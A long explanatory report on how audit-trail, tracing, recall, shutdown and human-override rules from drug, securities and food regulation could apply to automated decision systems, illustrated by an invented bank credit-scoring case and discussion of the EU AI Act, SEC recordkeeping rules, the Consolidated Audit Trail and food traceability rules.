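# Audit Trails, Recall, Shutdown and Human Override: What Automated Decision Systems Can Take from Drug, Finance and Food Regulation

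## What the practices are and which rules they come from

Regulated firms use audit trails, tracing, recall, shutdown and human override to account for what they did, find out how far a fault has spread and correct it. Regulators of medicines, financial markets and food have required most of these practices for decades. Software now helps to diagnose patients, decide on loans and run production lines, and lawmakers, especially in the European Union, have begun to ask the firms that build and use it for much the same practices. People disagree about how well practices designed for medicines, financial trading and food fit software, and the fit varies by practice.

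An invented case shows what each practice is for. On a Monday, a bank replaces its credit-scoring model with a new version that, unlike the old one, treats a blank "employer" field as unemployment. On Tuesday, the bank follows the score and refuses a loan to a self-employed plumber who has repaid every debt on time. She complains. The bank now has to work out what happened, who else the fault has affected, how to stop it, and who may reverse the refusal.

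Working out what happened requires an audit trail, which is a protected, time-stamped record of who or what did or changed something and, where the rules require it, why. In the plumber's case, it would have to include the application as the model received it, the score, the model version that produced it, and the name of whoever put that version into use.

To find the other applicants, the bank needs traceability, the ability to follow a unit back to its sources and forward to everyone who received it. For food and medicines, the unit is usually a lot, meaning a quantity that a firm made or packed under the same conditions and marked with one identifying code. The nearest counterpart in software is a model version, meaning one fixed state of a model with its settings. The applicants the bank has scored with the new version since Monday are roughly in the position of customers who bought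 a jar from a bad lot, but they are easier to find because the bank has their names.

Stopping the fault involves two practices, shutdown and recall, which are easy to confuse. Shutdown means stopping a running system or process, by a person or automatically. Recall means removing or correcting a product already on the market because it is faulty or breaks the law. If the bank switches off the new version on Wednesday, it has shut the system down but has not carried out a recall. Tuesday's refusals still stand, and if a vendor supplied the same version to nine other lenders, they are still using it.

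Finally, a person overrides a system by replacing its output with another decision, or by setting aside its warning or limit. A loan officer who approves the plumber after the model has rejected the application overrides the model. Researchers have run experiments on whether loan officers with that freedom make better decisions than the model would have made alone.

### Why drugs, trading and food needed such rules

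Nobody can tell a sterile vial from a contaminated one by looking at it. Many laboratory tests destroy the unit tested, so a manufacturer can use them on only a small sample from a lot of many thousands. Drug law therefore regulates how medicines are made as well as the finished product. Under good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding rules on how manufacturers make, test, document and release medicines, the record of how a lot was made is a large part of the evidence that the lot is good.

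A trading firm's computers can send thousands of orders before a person watching the screen understands that something is wrong. Regulators therefore require firms to check each order automatically against set limits before it reaches the exchange, and European rules also require a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

Food law requires firms to record whom they bought from and whom they sold to, so that an investigator can trace food back through the supply chain one firm at a time. Investigators need these records because one packet of minced beef can contain meat from many animals, one bag of salad can contain leaves from several farms, and customers have usually thrown the packet away by the time they fall ill.

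A trained model has each of these problems to some degree. It can process applications faster than anyone can review them, and its developers often build it from data gathered from many sources. It is also hard to inspect. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU law of that name, notes that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it difficult to judge whether a job applicant or a benefit claimant was unfairly disadvantaged. Unlike a vial, though, a model is not used up by testing, so a bank that has kept the version and the application can run the plumber's case again, change one field at a time, and see which field made the difference.

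### The regulators and what they can compel

The main authorities in the United States and the European Union differ a good deal in what they can order a firm to do.

| Field | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines and medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants, approves products and can withdraw approval. It can order recalls of devices and of biological products such as vaccines. For most other medicines it can only request a recall, and go to court if the firm refuses. | National agencies inspect plants, license drug manufacturers and order products off the market. The European Medicines Agency evaluates medicines and coordinates the national agencies. |
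| Trading | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can demand a broker's records, seek fines, and suspend or revoke its registration. | National securities regulators can demand records, fine firms and suspend trading. The European Securities and Markets Authority drafts common technical rules. |
| Lending | By statute, the bank regulators and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can examine lenders' files and make them stop a practice or compensate customers. | The European Central Bank supervises the largest euro-area banks and can withdraw a licence. National authorities enforce consumer credit law. |
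| Food | The FDA can order a recall of most foods and suspend a plant's registration. The Department of Agriculture, which covers meat and poultry, cannot order a recall, but it can detain products and withdraw the inspectors without whom a slaughterhouse may not operate. | National authorities can order recalls and close premises. The European Food Safety Authority gives scientific advice and has no enforcement powers. |

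The FDA can order recalls of some products, such as lettuce and pacemakers, but not of others, such as ordinary blood-pressure tablets. Much of the American system relies on requests, which firms accept because the alternatives (seizure, an injunction, a public warning) are worse. American drug law is a weak model for "recall powers" over algorithms because it mostly lacks such powers.

Several of these regulators already have authority over automated decisions. The FDA can act on much diagnostic software because the law classes it as a medical device. Lending regulators can act on a credit model because the lender is legally responsible for a refusal, even when a model produced it.

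### What an automated decision system is

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, product or process, or supplies the output that in practice settles it. The definition includes the second kind because a clerk who is formally the decision-maker may sign whatever a score recommends. Anyone who wants to know why a plumber didn't get a loan then has to look at the score.

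Some of these systems apply a rule that a person wrote, such as "refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income". An auditor can read the rule, and the same application gets the same answer until someone edits the rule.

Other systems use a model that its developers trained on past cases and then froze. Nobody wrote its rule. The training process set thousands or billions of numbers so that the model's outputs matched old outcomes, and reading the numbers tells an auditor very little. But the version holds still, so an investigator can rerun it. (There is an exception for models that pick their output partly at random, as language models often do. They can give two answers to one application, and then the version and the input are not enough to reproduce what happened.)

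A third kind of model keeps learning after its release, adjusting itself to the cases it handles. Every practice borrowed from manufacturing is awkward to apply to such a model. The state of the model that scored the plumber on Tuesday may no longer exist on Wednesday unless someone saved a copy. The model also has no obvious lots, because a slightly different version scored each applicant, and a fault may have developed over weeks and not be traceable to a single release.

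EU law covers both frozen and learning models. Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the definition includes models that never change once released. A plain rule like the 40% one probably falls outside it, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also draws these distinctions in a list of codes it added to the Act in July 2026. The codes describe which kinds of system an outside assessment body is competent to assess, and they distinguish between expert systems, machine learning on structured data, and systems that "learn from their environment". They do not set different duties for each kind.

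So "automated decision system" is a wider term than the Act's "AI system". If a badly written fixed rule had refused the plumber, she would be no better off, but the bank's duties under the Act might be quite different.

### The EU AI Act and where it stands

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published it in July 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. According to the Commission, it bans nine practices (including social scoring), attaches the heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, and leaves most other systems with light obligations or none. The Commission lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example of high risk.

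European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, sets out two ways a system can enter the high-risk category. The first is through product safety law, which covers a system that is a product already regulated by EU law, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an assessment by an independent body. Many AI medical devices enter this way. The second applies regardless of product and covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including consumer credit scoring. High-risk status brings duties for the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, and for the deployer, who uses it. These include keeping logs and arranging human oversight, as Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. Providers must also take corrective action when a system turns out not to comply.

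The Act also has its own definition of recall, which in the European Commission's *Article 3* covers any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or "disabling the use" of it. A recalled jar of food has to be returned or thrown away, but a vendor that hosts its model on its own servers can recall it by switching it off, which makes recall and shutdown nearly the same. Neither changes the decisions the model has already produced.

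None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. Shortly before the earlier date, the European Union moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The legislators' reason was that technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities. The standards were indeed late. European Parliament Research recounts that the Commission requested them from the European standards bodies in May 2023, and that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Firms had been waiting for the standards because a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. The bodies published one, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in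 draft.

Under the amended text, a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly. The European Union specified that one unit is enough, so a vendor that has lawfully sold a scoring system to a single bank by then can keep selling the same type and model to others on the old terms, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed. For other systems, much depends on whether retraining counts as a significant change. The recitals of the original Act equate such a change with a "substantial modification", but that term presupposes an earlier official assessment, which these older systems never had. A lender that retrains its model every month on fresh data and changes nothing else cannot be sure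 whether the system is still exempt. The rule also gives firms a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even if it is faulty.

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. For a bank's credit model, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The Commission's AI Office alone oversees some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions where a sector has its own supervisor. In 2026 the European Union gave the Office powers similar to a drug inspector's. The Office can enter premises, order a firm to give access to a system and explain it, make the firm preserve data and documents, and have a system withdrawn or recalled. A firm that does not comply faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day.

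The Act's treatment of medical devices may change again before the date set for them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying device law. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the proposal would keep AI devices within the scope of the Act but free them from its high-risk requirements, though the Commission could later bring some requirements back through device law. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), expects the EU to settle how the two sets of rules fit together mainly through that revision. The proposal is not yet law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote on it in December. The EU has already made a similar change for machinery, moving it out of the Act's direct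 requirements and into its own sector's law.

Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the 2026 amendments are more cosmetic than real and mainly gave Brussels more time. That seems about right for credit scoring, where the duties on logs and oversight remain and only the date has changed. The criticism is less fair for products, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's requirements can be replaced by equivalent ones in existing product law. If it allows many replacements, a maker of diagnostic software could mostly have to follow the device rules it already knows.

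## Audit trails: records that let an outsider reconstruct a decision

The bank in the invented case must find out why it refused a plumber a loan. A drug manufacturer has a similar task when a bad lot leaves its plant. American drug law has the most exact wording for the record both need, in 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's 1997 rules on electronic records. Section 11.10, listed in the eCFR as *Controls for closed systems*, requires "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" of the entries and actions by which operators create, modify or delete records. "Computer-generated" means that the system writes the entry itself, so an employee cannot forget it or leave it out. A change to a record must not hide the earlier information. The firm must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself, and FDA inspectors may read and copy it.

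In the typical offence behind such rules, a laboratory analyst tests a sample, sees it fail, deletes the result and runs more tests until one passes. The final report accurately describes the last test but leaves out the failures, which an inspector can find only if the system recorded the deletions.

Inspectors expect data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, or ALCOA for short. Each requirement rules out a different fault in the bank's file on the plumber. If the log names only "system user", nobody can attribute the decision. If it lists her income as "feature 117" and the bank has lost the key to the numbering, the entry is not legible. A file that staff put together after she complained is not contemporaneous. And if the bank kept only a tidied copy of her application, with "unemployed" where she had left a blank, it has thrown away the original, the only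 record that would have exposed the fault.

Firms objected to the cost of Part 11. According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA responded in 2003 by announcing that, for the time being, it would not enforce several of the part's requirements, including the one on audit trails. But the underlying GMP rules, which require complete and accurate production and laboratory records, still applied, and inspectors have continued to cite laboratories that delete results or switch off their audit trails.

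The EU's counterpart is Annex 11 of its GMP guide, on computerised systems. The 2011 text is softer than Part 11 in that manufacturers only have to consider building in an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. It is stricter in that they have to document the reason for each change or deletion of relevant data, which section 11.10 does not require. They also have to review the trails regularly, which makes the trails more useful than if they were read only after a scandal.

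European and international drug inspectors have since drafted a tougher version of the 2011 text, and the Commission opened a consultation on it in July 2025, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. Under the draft, a system would automatically log every manual interaction, including changes to settings and access rights. It would store the old and new values and prompt the user for a reason. Nobody could edit the trail. Only an administrator not involved in production could switch it off, and the system would log that too. The same package included a new Annex 22 on AI. The 2011 text was still in force in April 2026, according to *GMP Annex 22 readiness* (2026).

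All these texts are mainly about people who edit records. A credit model can refuse ten thousand applicants overnight without editing a record, so a bank could comply fully with section 11.10(e) and still be unable to say how the model reached any of those refusals. The obscure section 11.10(k) is more useful for models because it requires firms to keep an audit trail of how their system documentation developed and changed over time. A bank that applied the same idea to the model itself would have a dated history of the model's versions.

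### Locking a record or logging its changes

Financial regulators had a different problem, how to stop brokers from rewriting their books. For years, SEC Rule 17a-4 required broker-dealers that kept records electronically to use storage that no one could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), a final rule in force since January 2023, added an audit trail as an alternative.

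Suppose a clerk corrects an order from 1,000 shares to 10,000. With WORM storage, the firm writes a second record and the first stays where it was. With an audit trail, the firm may change the record in its ordinary database, provided that it can re-create the original. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, lists what the trail must contain:

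- every modification and deletion of the record or any part of it
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes it
- the identity of the person who did so, if there was one
- whatever else the firm needs to show that the record is authentic and to re-create the original.

The SEC made the change so that firms could keep records in the systems they already used to run their business. Under WORM, they had often needed a separate archive just for the regulator.

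The rule also covers access to the records, which people who write about AI logs tend to skip. Either a senior executive or an outside party must agree in writing to hand over the records, and a cloud company that stores them can agree in writing not to impede the regulator. On request, the firm must supply each record and its audit trail in a format that common software can open. A bank whose scoring vendor holds all the logs would need a similar agreement, or it might learn during an investigation that it has no right to them.

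The law firm WilmerHale points out in *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) that the rule's audit trail covers only the final records a firm must keep, not drafts or the earlier versions of a record that changes during the day. That is sensible enough for a ledger of trades. But under the same rule, a lender that recalculates scores every hour could keep only the evening figure and lose the 11 o'clock score on which it refused someone.

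### Debugging logs, summary reports and explanations

Most software already writes logs, and a vendor may offer these as an audit trail. Developers write debugging logs to find out why a program crashed or slowed down. They record whatever seemed useful at the time, change the format without notice, and usually let new entries overwrite old ones after days or weeks. Such a log might show that the scoring service answered a request at 10:42 in 80 milliseconds but contain nothing about the person being scored.

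A regulator looking for discrimination will want summary figures, such as a model's 61% approval rate in March, but nobody can reconstruct an individual refusal from them. An investigator with a full audit trail can recompute those figures and check them.

An audit trail contains the records needed to test an explanation of a decision, though it may not include an explanation itself. An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did. It may be wrong, and a firm can write it long after the event. When a company asks a language model why it refused an application, the model generates new text, which need not describe the computation that produced the refusal.

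### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The largest audit trail of automated decisions is probably the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, which covers orders for American shares and listed options. Before it existed, regulators pieced events together from several partial sources. These included a trail of orders in Nasdaq shares required by one settlement, records required by another settlement with the options exchanges, and a system for requesting data on completed trades from brokers. In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC describes merging these sources as slow and error-prone, partly because they did not always share a field for matching records. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single system in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges reported it complete only in July 2024.

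Brokers and exchanges report each event in the life of an order: its origin or receipt, each routing, each receipt of a routed order, and every modification, cancellation and execution. Each firm assigns the order its own identifier, so an order that passes from broker A to broker B to an exchange has three. The central system links each identifier to the next, in what the plan calls a daisy chain, and gives the whole chain a single number. An investigator can then trace a trade on the exchange back to the customer's broker, or start from the broker and see where each piece of a large order went.

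Recording cancelled orders is a large part of the CAT's purpose. In spoofing, a trader places orders with no intention of trading, to make others believe that demand is rising, and cancels them once the price has moved. The older request system covers only completed trades, so it omits the orders that moved the price. Similarly, a lender that logged only the loans it granted could not study its refusals. Regulators also use the CAT for routine surveillance across markets and for reconstructing market events.

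Matching events from different firms also requires clocks that agree. A rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would make firms keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, check them before the market opens and during the day, and store the results for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). A trading program can do a lot in 50 milliseconds, so timestamps alone can't always show which of two firms acted first. Reconstructing events must also rely on the links between identifiers.

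The CAT has a limit that bears directly on AI. It records what a firm's program did in the market, event by event, but does not contain the program. An investigator who sees a burst of strange orders still has to go to the firm for the code and its settings.

### What the CAT costs and whom it exposes

In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Savings cut that to about $188 million by November 2025, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the 2016 estimate.

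Much of the overrun came from the volume of records. The plan assumed roughly 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If the two counts measure the same thing, volume was about ten times what was planned, and the cost per million records fell from about $3.80 to about $1.60 while the total bill more than quadrupled. The SEC's staff found that options quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

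Brokers complained about control as much as money. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, govern the system. Brokers have no vote, although under the current formula those on the buying and selling sides pay two thirds of the fees. FINRA also objects that four families of affiliated exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the previous funding formula. CAT LLC, the exchanges' joint company, then had to rely on its reserve, which its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) showed running out around the end of September 2026. The SEC approved a temporary formula in March 2026, and the American Securities Association, a trade group that has led the opposition, promptly challenged that one in court too.

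The association's other objection concerns privacy. Its president, Chris Iacovella, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", open to warrantless government surveillance and foreign hackers (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC has gradually reduced the personal data the CAT collects. It dropped social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, then the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals in February 2025. A January 2026 order made both changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the operators delete what the system already held. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, had defended the system's security but asked for an end to collecting retail investors' personal information.

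A coded customer number remains. Regulators can still use it to follow one customer across brokers, but to learn who the customer is they must ask the brokers, who have ten business days to answer a request through the older system. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since most surveillance starts from a pattern of orders and regulators need a name in only a few cases.

In April 2026 the SEC asked for comment on the whole design of the CAT, including whether to abolish it. Hardly any of the main parties wanted to lose the data. The Healthy Markets Association, which represents investors who favour more transparent markets, had called the system an "essential governmental tool" and wanted Congress to pay for it. SIFMA, the brokers' main lobby, took a similar position on funding in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. On 20 November the SEC proposed roughly that arrangement,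 in which it would own and run the system with money from Congress and firms would report substantially the same data directly to it. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Data will be kept for less time than before, though, because a March 2026 order lets the operators delete anything older than three years (RegAlert, *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs*, 2026).

The cost argument is weak for lending, because a bank makes one decision per application and each application takes up only a few kilobytes. It is stronger for a production line where a camera photographs every tablet and each photograph is an input. The privacy argument applies more to lending than to the production line. The SEC could remove names from the CAT because an order makes sense without them. A lender can also store names separately, but the plumber's income, debts and employment are the input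 itself. Nobody can rerun the decision without them, so the bank has to keep this sensitive data to be accountable for how it used it.

### What the AI Act requires of logs

Three articles of the AI Act deal with logs, and for credit scoring they apply from December 2027. Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout the system's lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks must keep them as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

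Article 12 does not define "event". It lists three purposes for recording events: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. These all concern how the system behaves over time. The article mentions "traceability" in general, but does not list reconstructing one person's refusal as a purpose. It sets minimum contents for the records only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

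A provider of credit scores might therefore argue that a log of error rates and version changes is enough. The wording gives that reading some support, but a deployer would struggle to answer a complaint with such a log. Technical standards may fill the gap, though the one on logging is still in draft. The articles also lack the older rules' express duties to stop people from altering the logs and to keep the original value after a change. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. A drug maker's audit trail lasts as long as the record it protects, while a small lender's vendor could delete the plumber's entry before she learns that other self-employed people had the same trouble.

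### Replaying one decision

A better test of a log is whether an outsider can use it to run the decision again. For the plumber's refusal, the bank would need to log at least the fields below. The case and its figures are invented.

| Field | In the plumber's record | What nobody can establish if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input, as the model received it | Her application with the employer field blank, and that day's credit-bureau data | Whether the model worked from correct facts. The bureau's file will have changed since. |
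| Model version | Version 8, in use since Monday | Whether Monday's change caused the refusal, and who else received a score from the same version |
| Settings | "Blank employer: treat as unemployed" | Whether a rerun repeats the original conditions |
| Threshold | Refuse below 600 | Whether her score was low or the bank had become stricter |
| Output | Score 571, refused, Tuesday 10:42 | Whether the rerun gives the same result as the original |
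| Reviewer | The loan officer's name, and "accepted" | Whether a person considered the case, and who could have reversed it |
| Reason for change | The note approving version 8 | Why the bank introduced it, and whether anyone had tried it on self-employed applicants |

Settings are in principle part of a model version, but they have their own line because staff can often change them without changing the version number. A log that recorded only "version 8" would then describe two different systems.

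The investigator first loads version 8 with the recorded settings, feeds in the stored input and gets 571. The match is good evidence that the record is complete and that nobody has tampered with it. Next she runs the same input through version 7 and gets 648, well above the threshold, so the change of version led to the refusal. She then returns to version 8 and enters "self-employed" in the one field the applicant left blank, which raises the score to 655. She now knows that the blank caused the refusal, and the bank can search its log for everyone else who has left that field blank since Monday.

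If the bank had not kept the input, she could have shown that version 8 mishandles blanks, but not that it had done so in the plumber's case. Without the threshold, she would not have known whether a score of 571 was a pass. The last two rows of the table concern the people involved and play no part in the computation, so firms are probably more likely to neglect them. The student lender Earnest, discussed under lending, got into trouble partly because of overrides its staff had not recorded.

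Replaying a decision requires access to a working copy of the model version that made it, as well as a log. A bank can store a conventional scoring model on an ordinary disk, but it cannot keep a copy of a large language model it rents from a vendor, and vendors retire old versions on their own timetable. The contract could oblige the vendor to keep each version available for as long as the bank must keep its credit files. If a model keeps learning in use, the bank needs either a saved copy for each decision or a starting copy and a complete record of every update since.

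### Models that give different answers to the same input

The randomness in a language model's choice of words comes from a starting number, the seed, so if the log includes the seed, a rerun can in principle make the same choices. In practice it may not, because a hosted model processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. A tiny difference in rounding can change one word, and everything after that word may then differ. This can happen even with the deliberate randomness switched off.

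For such a model, the stored output becomes the main evidence of what happened, and it needs the protection that Rule 17a-4 gives to a broker's books. Replay is still useful for estimating how often the model refuses an application. Suppose the investigator runs the plumber's application 1,000 times and the model refuses it 300 times. The estimated refusal rate is 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate very likely lies between 27% and 33%. A single run could not have shown that the plumber would have got her loan on most attempts and was partly unlucky. If the rate drops to 2% once the employer field is filled in, the blank field is again the main cause of the refusals.

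The same method can expose a false record. If the log shows a refusal and 1,000 reruns produce none, then either the refusal was very rare or the log is wrong about the input, the version or the output. If a model refuses 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no refusals in 1,000 runs is about 1 in 23,000. A single rerun that ends in approval proves almost nothing, and a bank's lawyer should not be able to cite one as proof either way.

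A bank that keeps only one output per application would never find out that its system refuses the same person on some runs and not on others. Whether a lender should use such a system is a separate question.

### When the law asks for an explanation

An Austrian woman known in the court papers as CK wanted a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives a person subject to such a decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". CK asked for this information, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22).

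The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. A complete audit trail would therefore fail the Court's test, even if it would be useful to an inspector.

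The judges suggested that an explanation might be enough if it told her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For the plumber, that could be "with your employment filled in, you would have passed". The investigator learned this by changing one field and running the model again. The bank could not honestly say it without the stored input and the right version of the model. It could guess from general knowledge of how its scores work, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule that out.

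CK's case also shows why someone needs the underlying record even when the person affected does not. The Vienna court that referred the case had noticed that the company's disclosures pointed to good creditworthiness, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal. Even a clear explanation could not have settled whether the information was accurate. The company claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access when trade secrets were at stake. The Court rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that relies on trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

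## Tracing: from a food lot or a medicine pack to a model version

Once the bank knows why it refused the plumber, it still has to find the other applicants the same fault affected. It also has to trace the fault back to its cause, which may have caused faults in other versions of the model too. Food and medicine regulators want firms to be able to do both, and they have tried several ways to make that possible.

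### Two ways to trace food

Article 18 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the EU's general food law, requires food firms to record their suppliers and customers and to give the authorities this information on demand. This method is usually called "one step back, one step forward". Nobody has to record the whole route, and shops need not know who their customers are.

The method works badly when a firm mixes goods. The European Commission (2016) explains in its guidance that Article 18 does not expressly require firms to link incoming goods to outgoing ones, or to record how they split and combined batches. Recording a batch number is "very helpful" but optional. A packer that buys lettuce from six farms and ships to forty shops can therefore comply without knowing which farm's lettuce reached which shop. Stricter rules for particular foods fill some of the gap. For example, firms that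 trade in food of animal origin have had to pass on a lot reference since 2012.

The American Food Traceability Rule, which the FDA issued in 2022, attaches a record to each lot of the riskier foods on its list, including leafy greens, soft cheese and shell eggs. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* explains that whoever first packs the food gives the lot a traceability lot code, which every later firm must record and pass on. The rule names seven "critical tracking events": harvesting, cooling, first packing, landing from a fishing boat, shipping, receiving, and transformation, which includes mixing and repacking. For each event, the firm keeps specified "key data elements", such as the date, place, quantity and lot code.

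The American rule improves on Article 18 most in how it handles transformation. A processor that chops lettuce from six farms into one run of bags gives the run a new code and records the six old codes beside it, so the bags can still be traced to the farms. Firms must produce their records within 24 hours of an FDA request, or within another reasonable time the agency has agreed to. During an outbreak, most firms must also supply a sortable spreadsheet.

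### A rule that nobody has had to follow

Firms were supposed to comply from 20 January 2026. In August 2025 the FDA proposed a 30-month delay, and Congress then barred it from enforcing the rule before 20 July 2028.

*Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025), the FDA's proposal for the delay, gives industry's reasons. Firms did not routinely keep or share some of the required data, and their computer systems often could not exchange it. Distributors had trouble getting lot codes from suppliers and passing them on to retailers at a reasonable cost. Even well-prepared firms worried, because their records would depend on what less prepared partners sent them. The FDA considered a staged start and rejected it for much the same reason. Its investigators generally begin at the shop or restaurant, and if one firm along the route fails to pass on the lot code, they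 cannot benefit from the work of the firms before it.

Some consumer groups objected that people would wait longer for the benefits, and the FDA's own figures support them. At a 3% discount rate, its central estimate is that the delay saves firms $54 million a year and costs the public $91 million a year in lost benefits, averaged over twenty years. Both figures are very uncertain, and the lost benefits could be between $7 million and $260 million.

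Congress also told the FDA to look for "additional flexibilities" in tracking by lot. In October 2026, *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026) reported on draft guidance that would reduce the duties of certain businesses. *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* (Marler, 2026) argues that the lot code is the only part of the rule that shortens a search, and that flexibility about it would leave firms with only the paperwork. Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, overstates this a little, since dates and places also narrow a search, but investigators can't use them to trace food through a step where lots are mixed. Congress has to decide whether to keep the provision in the next funding bill, and the current stopgap expires on 11 December.

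### What the lettuce outbreaks show about records

In the summer of 2026, the parasite *Cyclospora*, which causes diarrhoea that can last for weeks, infected thousands of Americans through iceberg lettuce. The CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) dates the first linked illness to 14 June. By 13 July the CDC knew of more than 400 infections in four states. On 16 July the FDA announced that it had traced lettuce served at Taco Bell restaurants to a single supplier, and the next day Taylor Farms de Mexico recalled all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. The FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) gives a final count of 12,883 confirmed cases in 21 states, including 570 hospitalisations and two deaths. Most of these people fell ill before the recall. At the peak, more than 1,000 people were infected in a single day, so finding the supplier even a day or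 two sooner might have spared many people.

It is less clear that missing records caused the delay. Marler writes that the search took weeks, largely because records between the packer and the restaurants "likely" lacked matching lot codes. This is an inference, and he has an interest in the case because his firm represents many of the victims. The FDA's published account does not mention missing records. A case of this illness can also take up to six weeks to reach the CDC, and lot codes would not shorten that time.

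The finding was coarse, though, pointing to one company and a whole growing region. When the CDC declared the outbreak over on 11 September, the FDA was still investigating how the lettuce had become contaminated. In October, *FDA found Cyclospora at Taylor Farms lettuce operation* (Beach, 2026) reported that the agency had found the parasite where the lettuce was grown and processed. Meanwhile, Californian growers ploughed under a third of their crop, according to *California Lettuce Was Never Implicated* (Marler, 2026).

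An outbreak in 2018 is better evidence that poor records slow a search. That spring, *E. coli* in romaine lettuce from the Yuma region, on the border of Arizona and California, infected 210 people in 36 states and killed five. Investigators had to piece together the lettuce's routes from thousands of records, and most patients had eaten bagged, chopped lettuce that could contain leaves from several farms. The investigators could narrow the source only to 36 fields on 23 farms. They did trace one cluster, at a prison in Alaska, to a single farm, because the prison had bought whole heads rather than mixed, chopped lettuce. In the meantime, officials told the public to avoid all romaine from Yuma. *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule* (Beach, 2026) reports that the Safe Food Coalition, an alliance of consumer groups, cited a 2018 warning against a whole region's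 romaine when it asked Congress in August 2026 to lift the bar on enforcement.

### Medicines: a number on every pack

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 extends tracing from the lot to the individual pack. Manufacturers of most prescription drugs must print a barcode on each pack, and the barcode must contain a product code, a serial number, the lot number and the expiry date. Giving every pack its own number is called serialisation. It helps with recalls, but Congress was at least as worried about counterfeit and stolen drugs. If two packs with the same serial number turn up in different cities, at least one is a fake. A pharmacist with a suspicious pack can have its number checked against the manufacturer's records, and the manufacturer must answer within 24 hours.

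Each seller sends the buyer an electronic record of the sale, including the serial numbers, and both keep it for six years. The Act in its final form no longer requires sellers to pass on the history of earlier sales, so each firm holds records only of its own purchases and sales, much as under Article 18. But the serial numbers let an investigator follow one pack from firm to firm without guessing which of a wholesaler's deliveries it came from.

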